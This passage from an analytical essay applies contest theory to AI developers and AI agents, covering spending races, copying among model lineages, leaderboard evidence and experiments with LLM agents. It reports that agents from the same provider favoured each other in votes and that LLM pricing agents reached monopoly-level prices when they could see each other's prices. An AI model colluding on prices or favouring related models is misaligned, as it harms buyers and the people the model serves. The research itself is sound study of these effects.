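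Heavy spending could reduce the number of lineages. Leininger suggested in 2008 that populations would shrink as contests used up the resources their members live on, and that groups able to suppress heavy spending would have an advantage. With r = 1.5 and five lineages competing in pairs, the two bidders in each contest spend about 94 in total, and each expects to earn about 3. If two lineages fail, the total rises to 112.5 and each bidder expects to lose about 6. Those losses could cause further failures, although nobody seems to have modeled this process for AI agents.

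### When copies compete with each other

The formula for x<sub>ESS</sub> assumes that each of the N rivals can change its rule separately. But copies of one AI system change together, and in an open marketplace they may bid against each other. When they do, any extra spending is wasted for the lineage, because both copies spend more and their chances stay even.

Suppose N lineages each have the same large number of copies, and a lineage spreads according to its copies' average earnings. Each contest is between two agents, and an agent's opponent is a copy from its own lineage with probability s. If one lineage raises its spending, it gains only in the fraction 1 − s of its contests where it meets others. The harm to the other lineages shrinks by the same factor, but the cost of the extra spending does not. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

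$$x_{ESS} = (1-s)\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}\cdot\frac{rV}{4}$$

With two lineages, r = 1 and a prize of 100, each agent spends 50 if copies never meet. If agents are paired at random, about half of all contests are between copies, and spending falls to 25, the Nash level. If 80 percent of contests are between copies, spending falls to 10. Selection then favors spending less than the Nash level, even though it still acts on relative success.

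When 1,000 agents from two equal lineages are matched at random, stable spending is about 25.03, exactly the same as for 1,000 agents with separate rules. Having few lineages therefore leads to high spending only if agents mostly compete against other lineages. Developers usually meet this condition because a developer seldom bids against itself. Agents in a marketplace may not meet it if most bidders run on two popular models and all copies of a model share a spending rule. With r = 1.5 and two lineages, overdissipation occurs only if agents from the same lineage meet in fewer than a third of contests.

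Agents that recognize their copies could save their spending for other opponents. In the example with two lineages and random matching, they would spend almost nothing against copies and 50 against the other lineage. Average spending per agent would still be 25, but combined spending would equal the full value of the prize in half the contests and be close to zero in the rest.

There is slight evidence that related models favor each other. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games in which seven agents with anonymized names talked, voted each other out and finally chose a winner. Finalists were 8.3 percentage points more likely to get a vote from an agent from their own provider than from an agent from another provider. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, while the 3.7 points for Anthropic finalists could easily be due to chance. Murphy never put two copies of the same model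 in one game, and an agent gives up nothing by casting a final vote, so the result is only weak evidence that related models would restrain their spending against each other.

Separate ownership can undo the restraint between copies of a model. If a thousand companies use the same model but each adjusts its agent's budget to its own results, the agents' spending rules change independently, and an agent gains nothing from sparing another company's copy.

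## How winner-take-most outcomes change spending

Having few lineages raises spending above the Nash level, but total spending also depends on how decisive the contest is. When all rivals compete in the same contest, the total is rV.

### What r measures

If one rival spends twice as much as another, its odds of beating that rival are 2<sup>r</sup> to one. In a two-way contest, the bigger spender therefore wins 59 percent of the time when r = 0.5, 67 percent when r = 1, and 80 percent when r = 2.

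A low r means that luck, habit or differences in taste mostly decide the outcome, while a high r means that buyers act on small advantages or that only first place wins a prize. The table shows total spending when three rivals compete for a prize of 100.

| r | Nash total | ESS total | Each rival's expected payoff at the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 53 | 80 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 80 | 120 | −6.7 |
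| 1.5 | 100 | 150 | −16.7 |

Selection on relative success raises spending by half in every row, but in the first row the rivals still keep a fifth of the prize. The last row shows the most decisive contest in which three rivals can settle on a fixed level of spending.

### When the biggest spender always wins

As r grows without limit, Tullock's contest turns into an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone pays their own bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Ireland gives the pursuit of patents and contracts as examples. No fixed bid can be an equilibrium, so rivals have to bid unpredictably. If one rival always spent 60 on a prize of 100, the other could spend 61 and win every time. If both spent 100, either would do better by dropping out.

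In the Nash equilibrium for two rivals competing for a prize worth 100, each bids a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of 40 then wins 40 percent of the time, so it brings in 40 on average, which equals the amount spent. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even on average, so neither rival can do better by bidding differently. Each spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize.

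Bidders who maximize relative payoff have more at stake than self-interested bidders. Winning adds V to a bidder's own payoff and lowers the others' average by V/(n−1), so the difference between winning and losing is nV/(n−1), as in the transfer contest. They bid as self-interested rivals would for a prize of that size, and their expected total spending rises to nV/(n−1). If V is 100, this is 200 for two rivals, 150 for three and about 111 for ten.

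Each of two rivals now picks an amount between 0 and 200. Together they spend more than the prize is worth in seven contests out of eight. Even the winner alone spends more than 100 in three contests out of four.

These totals agree with Ireland's result for contests that the biggest spender always wins. For three rivals, both the total of 150 and the Nash total of 100 match the last row of the table. Raising decisiveness from 1.5 to its extreme therefore does not increase average spending. Predicted overspending depends heavily on whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, but hardly at all on whether it is 5 or 50.

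Capping bids at the value of the prize, here 100, doesn't prevent overspending either. With two lineages, Ireland's capped bidders both spend 100 every time, and each loses 50 on average. With four lineages competing in pairs, a bidder spends 100 half the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 67, so each pair spends 133 on average.

Differences in ability reduce the waste. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) models a tournament in which candidates spend money to prove how able they are, and the prizes go to those who appear most able. In one version there is a single prize, abilities are spread evenly, and a candidate with twice the ability pays half as much for the same signal. Two candidates then waste 50 percent of the prize on average, three waste 67 percent and ten waste 90 percent. These match the Nash totals for Tullock's contest with r = 1, even though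 the best signal always wins in the tournament. Weaker candidates hold back because matching a strong one would cost them too much. Offering more prizes reduces the waste further. The candidates in this model care only about their own payoffs, so the figures leave out any effect of selection on relative success.

### When both sides pay until one quits

In a price war, two developers might both sell below cost until one gives up. Biologists call this a *war of attrition*. Both sides spend resources for as long as the contest lasts, and the one willing to hold out longer takes the prize. Unlike the winner of an all-pay auction, the winner spends only as much as the loser.

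Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100 dollars, and each pays one dollar for every day it holds out. Drossel explains in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* that no fixed holding time is stable, because a rival that holds out slightly longer wins every time at almost the same cost. In a very large population, the stable rule is to quit at random, with the same small chance each day. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) gives the average planned holding time as V, the value of the prize, which means 100 days in this example. The contest ends when the first side quits, after 50 days on average, so the two sides together spend an average of 100 dollars.

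Contests between rivals that care only about their own payoffs also have equilibria without fighting. *War of attrition with implicit time cost* describes cases where one side quits at once because the other is certain to wait long enough.

With two lineages and selection on relative success, the cost of fighting drops out of the comparison. If the loser quits after t days, the winner gets V − t and the loser gets −t. The winner's lead is

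$$(V - t) - (-t) = V$$

The lead is worth 100 dollars however long the war lasts. Either side can win by holding out longer than the other's rule prescribes, and only their budgets limit how long the war can last. If each side has 1,000 dollars, together they can spend up to 2,000 dollars fighting over a lead worth 100.

A third lineage changes this. If N lineages compete in pairs, a rival's relative payoff includes only 1/(N−1) of the harm to its opponent, so its own costs no longer cancel completely. Applying Schaffer's condition to the war of attrition gives an average planned holding cost, and an expected total for the two sides, of

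$$\frac{N}{N-2}\,V$$

Expected total spending is 300 with three lineages, 200 with four and 125 with ten, and it approaches 100, the figure for a large population, as the number of lineages grows. The formula has no finite value for two lineages. Having few lineages is therefore more dangerous in a war of attrition than in an all-pay auction, where bidders drawn in pairs from three lineages spend 150.

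The closest published check comes from a related game, the *dollar auction*, in which two bidders take turns raising their bids, the higher bidder wins, and both pay their last bids. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues prove that if both bidders care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit, they keep bidding until they have spent most of their budgets. With a prize of 100 and budgets of 900 each, one pays 900 and the other 800, so both finish 800 worse off.

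Selection on relative success meets that condition when there are two lineages, but not when three lineages compete in pairs, because each bidder then counts only half of its opponent's loss. In the three-lineage case, with the same prize and budgets, the theorem implies that the first bidder offers 6 and the other passes.

That sudden change probably exaggerates the protection a third lineage gives. The theorem assumes that bidders know each other's budgets and goals and never randomize. Waniek and colleagues point out that bidding wars return when bidders can randomize, as Leininger found in 1989, and that people in experiments pay considerably more than a dollar for a dollar.

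Even a large population does not protect against spite if operators judge agents only by which of two outlasted the other. The standard equation for evolution in large populations compares each strategy with the population average. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) replaced that comparison with one based on local outcomes and found that spite could then evolve.

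In a real price war the costs are rarely equal, so they don't cancel exactly. Suppose two developers fight over customers worth $12 billion, and one loses $1 billion a month while the other loses $1.5 billion. If the second cares only about its own earnings, it should carry on only if it expects the first to quit within eight months. But if it cares about its lead over the first, it falls behind by just $0.5 billion a month, and winning instead of losing improves its relative position by $24 billion. It could then justify holding out for 48 months, by which time the two would have lost a combined $120 billion. The first developer has even less reason to stop, since every month of the war improves its relative position. Not all of that money is wasted, because customers benefit from the low prices.

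### Why nobody has measured r in AI

If Tullock's formula described the AI market exactly, r would be easy to calculate. For two developers A and B in a share contest,

$$r = \frac{\ln(\text{A's sales} / \text{B's sales})}{\ln(\text{A's spending} / \text{B's spending})}$$

If a developer outspent its rival two to one and made 80 percent of their combined sales, that would imply an r of 2. But developers don't publish what they spend on winning customers separately from what they spend on serving them. They also differ in skill, so a large market share might reflect better engineers rather than a bigger budget.

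Following the same two companies over time would control for any constant difference in skill, but sales would still affect spending. A developer whose model sells well can afford to spend more the next year, which makes spending look more effective than it is.

Leaderboards offer an indirect way to estimate r. LM Arena asks people which of two models gave the better answer and turns their votes into ratings. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If doubling a developer's spending raises its model's rating by k points, then r is about k/120. For r to exceed 1, doubling the spending must raise the rating by more than 120 points.

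*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* gives an example in which a model's ability grows with the logarithm of investment, which leads to nearly the same formula. The paper has data on ratings and usage but not on spending, so it can't show how many rating points a model gains when spending doubles.

### Users

The best models have become much closer in rating. According to *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, the rating gap between the leading model and the 10th fell by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the 50th fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

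This gives a rough hint about r. If a developer within 100 points of the leader spends half as much and is equally skilled, then doubling spending adds at most 100 points, and r in these votes is at most 0.83. Some developers near the top probably do spend less than half as much as the leader. But they may also be more efficient or have learned from the leader's work, in which case the true r could be higher.

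Money doesn't guarantee a lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago the best closed models had reached the scores of models that anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while Ergo, from the far richer Amazon, was 177 days behind. What each company spent on its model is unknown, so the comparison is better evidence about corporate wealth than about r.

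Other measures broadly agree that followers are months behind rather than years. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Public benchmark scores may therefore make followers look closer than they are.

Rivals tend to spend more when they are closely matched, whatever the value of r. Suppose r = 1, the prize is 100 and one of two rivals is four times as efficient with each dollar as the other. In Nash equilibrium they spend 32 in total, compared with 50 if they are equally efficient. If both maximize their lead, the totals are 64 and 100. Closely matched developers at the frontier are therefore a warning sign of overspending, though they don't show that the market is decisive.

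The best public data on how buyers respond to a lead come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, though sales figures would be more direct evidence. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds that models within 150 points of the leader handle 70 percent of the traffic the study could match to ratings. A model 150 points behind would win about 30 percent of direct comparisons with the leader, so most users avoid models that are clearly worse. But almost a third of this traffic goes to models further behind, perhaps because they are cheap.

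Usage has also spread out. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, a measure that gives less weight to small ones, rose 2.7-fold. One would not expect this if a slight lead won nearly everything. It may be partly because developers have different strengths. Models from Google and Meta, for example, do relatively well at creative writing and relatively badly at coding and math. A developer can therefore outspend everyone on coding without winning over people who want help with a novel. But OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that picks the model automatically.

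Users can switch quickly. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The rush suggests a high r, but the shortage limits r because a developer can't take most of a market that it can't serve. More data centers could therefore make the market more decisive.

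Price also affects which model buyers choose. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (October 2026) reported test scores of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 53 for the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Kimi. A buyer who cared only about quality would choose Opus for everything, but one with a large volume of routine work might accept Kimi's slightly lower score to halve the bill.

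Leads also lose their value fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall at about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. A developer that stops improving its model must soon compete with much cheaper ones.

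Cheaper technology does not in itself reduce spending in a contest. If every developer's dollar buys 13 times as much ability, the ratios in Tullock's formula stay the same, so spending does not change. Frankel and Kartik prove something similar for signaling, where the fraction wasted doesn't depend on how difficult the signals are. Falling prices also don't prove that a price war is under way, since the cost of running the models has fallen too.

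The evidence suggests that r is below 1 for general consumer use, where habits are strong and tastes differ. It is probably above 1 for businesses that buy programming help in bulk. These businesses can test models on their own work, and many can leave at short notice. A business may give all its tasks to a model that does slightly better on most of them, even though that model would win a blind vote only narrowly.

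### Chips and power

A data center site usually goes to one tenant, and a developer that is slightly faster or better funded may get it every time. For a single site, r is therefore probably well above 1. Over a year there are many sites and several chip suppliers, and a developer that loses one site can try for the next, so r for total capacity is closer to 1. If all buyers paid the same price per chip, each buyer's share of the chips would equal its share of the spending.

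Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says demand for chips still exceeds supply, so developers have a queue to compete over. The same page estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but most of that paid for capacity the company received, not for getting ahead of rivals. It is unknown how much more capacity a developer gets by spending more on its place in the queue.

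### Tasks and contracts

Agents competing for jobs may face the most decisive contests. If a buyer's software scores every proposal and awards the job to the highest score, a tiny advantage is enough to win, and the computing used for proposals works like bids in an all-pay auction. A judge whose scores vary between readings of the same proposal would make the contest less decisive, which means a lower r.

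The savings that Frankel and Kartik find depend on differences in ability, and agents running on the same model may hardly differ in ability. If their operators set budgets separately, these agents are evenly matched rivals, the case in which the all-pay auction is most wasteful. A buyer could reduce the waste by dividing a large job among several winners.

Researchers could also measure r most easily in this arena. They could give agents randomly chosen amounts of computing for writing proposals, keep the prices and the underlying model the same, and record who wins. Random assignment would rule out the possibility that success funds spending, and r would be the rate at which the odds of winning rise with computing.

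## What happens when competitors see each other's results

Evolutionary stability describes the level at which spending settles but doesn't explain how rivals reach it. Companies and AI agents most likely get there by imitation, seeing which competitor did best and copying its spending. This requires information about competitors, so the amount that rivals spend should depend partly on what they can see of each other.

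### Copying the top earner

Suppose three rivals share a prize of 100 in proportion to their spending. A rival that spends x when the three together spend X earns

$$\frac{x}{X}\,(100 - X)$$

Every dollar spent makes a profit while total spending is below 100 and loses money when it is above 100, so the biggest spender earns the most below 100 and loses the most above it.

If the three competitors spend 20, 22 and 30, they earn about 7.8, 8.6 and 11.7. The first two see that the third earns the most and switch to 30. Total spending rises from 72 to 90, and each competitor earns 3.3. The third also earns less than before because it no longer outspends the others.

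A rival that went back to 20 would earn 5, but the other two would earn 7.5 each, so it would soon copy them and return to 30. If a rival raises its spending to 32 instead, it earns slightly more than the others, and they copy it. Spending rises this way until each rival spends 33.3 and nobody makes a profit. This is the evolutionarily stable level for r = 1.

The same information can also hold spending down. A rival that sees the other two spend 60 between them can calculate that its most profitable reply is to spend about 17.5. If all three keep calculating their best replies, they converge on the Nash level of 22.2 each. The effect of visible results therefore depends on whether rivals copy each other or calculate their best replies.

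### Would anyone copy a loss?

When r is above 1, copying leads to losses. With r = 1.2, three rivals each end up spending 40 and losing 6.7. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objected that such players are implausibly irrational, since anyone can avoid a loss by spending nothing.

Sano's 2006 working paper describes the process behind this objection. After each round, players see what everyone spent and earned, and some of them copy one of the top earners. Very occasionally, a player experiments with a random amount. If players only copied, any level of spending would persist once everyone had adopted it. But a player who experiments with rV/n earns at least as much as the others, whatever level they all started from, so the others may follow. Where rV/n is evolutionarily stable, no single experimenter can earn more than the others once everyone spends that amount,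 so the group stays there nearly all the time if experiments are rare.

A small increase in spending can push the group into losses. Suppose all three competitors spend 33.3 with r = 1.2, so that they break even. One then spends 36 and loses about 0.6, while the other two lose about 1.0 each. Because the one who spent more now has the best result, the others copy its spending, and all three lose 2.7.

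Sano's remedy is to have players copy the top earner only if that player did not lose money. The move from 33.3 to 36 then fails to spread. When r is above 1, players in the long run almost always spend the full value of the prize between them, but no more. In the example, total spending settles at 100 instead of 120. This removes the overdissipation, but the rivals still waste as much as the prize is worth.

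The working paper also claims that plain copying leads each rival to spend rV/n in more decisive contests, for r up to the number of rivals. That looks doubtful. With three rivals and r = 2, each would spend 66.7 and lose 33.3. If one quit, it would break even while the others still lost money, so they would copy it. The next rival to spend even a small amount would then win the whole prize, and the others would copy that. Spending in contests this decisive seems more likely to swing between escalation and collapse than to settle.

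Sano's objection is also weaker outside the model. Players in the model have no reason to copy a loss, because each round is independent of the others. A developer may see a rival's losses as an investment in later profits and copy its budget anyway. Sano also studied only share contests, where a rival's result reflects its spending. In a lottery contest, the winner makes a profit in that round whenever it spent less than the prize, even if its way of spending loses money on average, so a rule against copying losers would do little to prevent losses.

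### When luck picks the winner

Copying works differently when luck decides who wins. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013), in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, show that if everyone copies the last winner of a lottery contest with r = 1, average spending in the next round is expected to be

$$\bar{x} + \frac{s^2}{\bar{x}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is average spending in this round and $s^2$ is its variance, a measure of how far apart the rivals' amounts are. Suppose three rivals spend 20, 30 and 40, for an average of 30. The one that spends 40 wins most often, so the winner's spending averages about 32. Copying therefore tends to push spending up, and unlike in a share contest, the push doesn't reverse once total spending exceeds the prize. In Fallucchi and colleagues' computer simulations, imitators who also made small random changes ended up spending the full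 value of the prize in share contests and more than that in lotteries.

Fallucchi and colleagues then tested 123 students at the University of Nottingham, in groups of three that stayed together for 60 rounds. Each round, every student received 1,000 points and decided how many to spend competing for a prize of 1,000 points. Some groups played a share contest and others a lottery, all with r = 1. After each round, about half the groups saw only their own choices and earnings, while the rest also saw what the other two members had spent and earned. A group's total spending per round should be 667 points in Nash equilibrium and 1,000 at the evolutionarily stable level.

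| Contest | What players saw | Average total, rounds 1–30 | Average total, rounds 31–60 | Contests with spending above the prize, rounds 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Own results | 842 | 657 | 6% |
| Share | Everyone's results | 884 | 794 | 23% |
| Lottery | Own results | 1,152 | 1,110 | 59% |
| Lottery | Everyone's results | 916 | 752 | 26% |

In the share contest, seeing everyone's results raised spending in the second half by 137 points. Imitation predicts such a rise, but the increase took spending only about 40 percent of the way from the Nash level to the evolutionarily stable level. In the lottery, the same information cut spending by 358 points.

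The difference seems to come from what players could work out from their own results. In a share contest, a player who spends 200 and receives a quarter of the prize can infer that total spending was 800. Players could therefore find their best reply without seeing the others' results, which mainly gave them someone to copy. In a lottery, a player learns only whether it won, so it needs to see what the others spent to find its best reply. For example, a player who saw that the other two had spent 800 between them could work out that it should spend only about 94.

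Fallucchi and colleagues also estimated how players changed their spending from round to round. In the second half of the share contest with full information, players closed about half the gap between their last choice and their best reply, and about a tenth of the gap to the top earner's choice. The pull toward the top earner was similar in the lottery, where the top earner was whoever had won the draw, so players were partly copying luck. The data show no sign that they worked out which choice had the best expected earnings and copied that instead. Calculation still influenced them more than copying did.

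The losses of lottery players who saw only their own results also count against Sano's appeal to good sense. In the last 30 rounds, 70 percent of these players earned less than if they had spent nothing. They couldn't copy a rival's spending, so imitation can't explain their losses, but the results show that people can keep losing money for a long time when luck makes the reason hard to see.

Luck can easily hide the loss from overspending. Suppose two people compete in a lottery for 100 with r = 1, and one always spends 25. If the other doubles its spending from 25 to 50, its average earnings fall by about 8 a round, but winning rather than losing a single round changes its earnings by 100. Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, tested whether such noise explains overspending. Players in two-person contests saw their opponent's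 choices, and some also saw what they would have earned in that round with a different choice. Average spending came close to the Nash level only when players received this extra information and luck played no part in their earnings.

Who controls the information also matters. In a follow-up lottery, Fallucchi and colleagues let players divide their spending between a public account, which the others could see, and a private one. Both improved the odds equally. In the second half, 88 percent of spending was private, and total spending averaged 1,196, about as high as when nobody could see what others spent. Everyone would have been better off with the lower spending of the open lottery, but each player could hide their spending without reducing their own odds.

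These effects may not appear quickly or in every kind of contest. Fallucchi and colleagues found no significant difference in the first 20 rounds of the lottery between players who saw everyone's results and those who saw only their own. Agents bidding for small jobs could complete 60 contests in an afternoon, but an AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so it may never get enough rounds to learn from.

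In contests that the biggest spender always wins, feedback may not matter. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) studies an all-pay auction in which two players bid twice and the higher total wins. Between bids, players learned either their opponent's exact first bid, who was ahead, or whether the first bid had passed a threshold. In equilibrium, the players' combined expected spending equals the value of the prize under all three kinds of feedback. Participants in the experiment bid more than that, but the kind of feedback made no significant difference.

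In theory, a player who falls behind should be more likely to give up. Large gaps did discourage participants, but less than predicted. Players who had spent more in the first stage also tended to bid more in the second, although they could no longer recover that money. Knowing that a rival is far ahead can therefore reduce spending somewhat, but by less than it would for a rational player.

### Language models that see their rivals

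Evidence on people may not carry over to AI agents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games. As of May 2026, Teo found no published comparison in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. Teo argues that models retrieve textbook solutions for well-known games, whereas people deviate from those solutions because they have limited ability to calculate. If so, models told the rules of a Tullock contest should spend close to the Nash level, which is less than most people spend.

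An experiment using only LLM agents offers some support. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. Every unit is worth the same, so this is a share contest with r = 1. Yao and colleagues report that when the prompt told agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, they played their best replies and converged on the Nash equilibrium, but the paper gives no data for this result.

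The longer experiment used a prize of 2. In the Nash equilibrium, two agents each bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. The prompt told them to maximize their total earnings over ten rounds and explained that lowering all bids by the same factor would reduce costs without changing the shares. It suggested signaling cooperation with a low bid, matching the opponent's low bids and punishing exploitation with a high bid. In one run, the two agents cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2. Over successive runs, they approached the outcome with the highest combined earnings.

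This is evidence that the agents could carry out a plan for cooperation, but not that they would have thought of one, because the prompt supplied the goal, the reason and most of the strategy. When Yao and colleagues asked agents to maximize long-run earnings without such hints, the agents changed their choices very slowly, and the result depended on where they started.

The bids of 0.1 and 0.2 also show how fragile such restraint would be under selection. The agent that bid 0.1 earned 0.57 and noted with approval in its written reasoning that this was more than the 0.50 it had earned before. It kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the other agent to follow. But the other agent was earning 1.13, about twice as much, so an operator who copied the more successful agent would have copied the higher bid.

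Yao and colleagues found that groups of more than two agents also learned to cooperate if they could see one another's individual bids, but not if they saw only the total. This should make no difference to a player that cares only about its own earnings, which depend on just its own bid and the total. Yao and colleagues attribute the result to a concern for fairness, which an agent can't apply without knowing who bid what. Seeing only the total also makes cooperation harder because an agent can't tell which of the others stopped cooperating, or whether one agent bid much more or many bid slightly more.

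Reciprocity also depends on there being enough future rounds to make cooperation worthwhile. In a related game, where two agents choose how much to produce and higher output lowers the price for both, Yao and colleagues had the opponent break the agreement in one round. The agent retaliated, then cooperated again after the opponent backed down. Near the end, with few or no rounds left, it stopped cooperating anyway.

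Research on pricing suggests the same. Sellers that avoid a price war resemble contestants that agree to spend less, since both give up an advantage over a rival to keep joint earnings high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents repeatedly set prices for similar products. When each saw a full record of past prices, including its rival's, they charged about as much as a monopoly would. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record with a summary, removed roughly half of the increase over the competitive price. Doing both lowered prices further.

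The agents' written notes suggest why. When the agents had a full record and could see rival prices, they discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war. When they saw only summaries and no rival prices, they did so in 3 to 6 percent, and most of their notes dealt with which prices had recently been profitable. The notes may not show what produced the decisions, but they are consistent with the change in prices.

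Bichler and colleagues warn against concluding that hiding prices always makes a market competitive. In one experiment, two differently designed agents sold the same product, and the one with the lower price got every sale. When both saw each other's prices, the market price stayed near the maximum allowed, 0.36. When one could no longer see its rival's price, the average price fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11. The agent with less information had learned from its own sales that high prices worked. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference means little.

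The comparison with contests is also limited because customers pay more when sellers hold prices up, whereas nobody else has to lose when contestants hold back wasteful spending. In markets where the cheaper seller got every sale, buyers kept 95 percent of the available gains when the agents saw only summaries of their own results, but only 15 percent when the agents saw full price records. A regulator who made it easier for AI developers to watch each other might therefore both reduce wasted training runs and raise subscription prices.

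### Seeing a rival stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from these remarks and ask what two developers would need to know about each other in order to stop.

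In their model, each of two firms keeps advancing its technology until it stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced technology creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this risk disappears once both have stopped. The firms do not choose how much to spend, and each sees only whether its rival has stopped.

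If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain ceiling. The ceiling is the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still, because the risk of disaster now matches the rate at which further progress raises its profits. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and stops too, since going on alone is no longer worth the risk. Both know this in advance, so neither keeps racing for fear of being the only one to stop.

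The ceiling need not be safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms divide a prize that grows with their technology, and the risk rate that they tolerate at the ceiling is

$$\beta + \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

β is the rate at which a firm's own progress enlarges its prize, and γ measures how strongly a technological lead shifts the shares, much as r does for spending. Perfect information ends the race, but the race continues to a higher risk rate when γ is larger. With β = 0.3, raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the tolerated risk rate from 0.3 to 0.8.

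The outcome is worse when a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, because the rival loses ground in the meantime while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium for both firms, although there may also be equilibria in which they stop. If the delay is short, both stop soon after the ceiling under fairly general conditions, because a firm gains little by outlasting its rival.

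How quickly a firm must notice that its rival has stopped depends on the stakes. In another example, racing brings disaster after one year on average, while two firms that stop together can keep their current profits. If both firms are certain to respond sensibly, racing forever is an equilibrium only when a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. A firm can gain by stopping even if there is only a small chance that its rival will notice before the disaster, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

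That changes if each firm suspects the other would never stop. If, in the same example, each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give a surprising pattern.

| Average time to notice that the rival has stopped | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| 1 year | Only race until disaster |
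| 6 months | Stop first and rely on a sensible rival to follow |

When firms take three years to notice whether a rival has stopped, a firm that waits to check risks disaster for a long time, so it may as well stop at the agreed date. When noticing takes one year, the risk of waiting is small enough that both firms wait to check, and neither stops. When it takes six months, firms notice quickly enough that one can risk stopping first. A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm unless it goes far enough or comes with more trust.

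All this assumes that firms care about their own profits. A firm that cared only about its lead over its rival would see no advantage in stopping together. If the two are level, its lead is zero whether both stop or a disaster ruins both. Selection on relative success could therefore remove the motive that makes monitoring work, although Fudenberg and Koh do not study this case.

### What this implies for AI developers and agents

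Revenue is probably the most harmful figure to publish on its own. Suppose three developers spend 50, 40 and 30 to compete for a prize of 100, which is split in proportion to their spending. Their revenues are about 42, 33 and 25, so the biggest spender appears to be winning. After subtracting their spending, they have lost about 8, 7 and 5, so the smallest spender has done best. Rivals that copy the developer with the most revenue will keep raising their spending even when the total is far above the prize. Publishing profits as well should limit the escalation, though rivals might still copy a leader whose losses they expect to be temporary.

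Benchmark scores have the same weakness, because they show how good a model is but not what it cost. Closely matched rivals tend to spend more, so frequent rankings probably increase spending currently, but the evidence is limited. Goel and colleagues note that two experiments with public leaderboards had contrasting results.

**Budgets** can raise or lower a rival's spending when they are revealed. Suppose a developer competes with one rival for a prize of 100 with r = 1. If it learns that the rival is spending 50, its best reply is about 21, but if the rival is spending 75, its best reply is only about 12. A developer that calculates its best reply would therefore cut back when a rival reveals a huge data center plan, while one whose rule is to match its rival's gigawatts would build more. Reliable figures should lower spending when luck matters and rivals have been overspending without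 knowing it. Fallucchi and colleagues' players hid their spending, which suggests that developers are unlikely to volunteer these figures, so they would have to come from audits or disclosure rules.

**Estimates of what a different budget would have earned** should lower spending most consistently, provided luck does not distort them. A marketplace could give agents these estimates by re-running a sample of past contests with shorter proposals. A developer can't repeat a year with a smaller training run, so its estimates would be much less reliable.

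Individual bids are more useful than totals for restraint among agents, but only if operators want their agents to maximize long-run earnings and keep those agents even when a rival earns more. If operators instead replace each agent with a copy of the current top earner, they can use the same data to see exactly which bid to copy.

**Proof that a rival has stopped** is the only information here that could end a race rather than slow it. If the rival is a developer, the proof would have to cover the training run itself, since a company can announce a pause and continue in private. It would also have to arrive quickly enough that neither side gains much by waiting for the other.

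## When spending enlarges the prize or benefits others

An agreement to spend less is worth having only if the spending is wasteful. The calculations so far hold the prize fixed, but AI spending has produced much better models, data centers that may outlast them, and a market that barely existed a few years ago. If spending enlarges the prize, a total that looks excessive for the original prize may be reasonable for the larger one.

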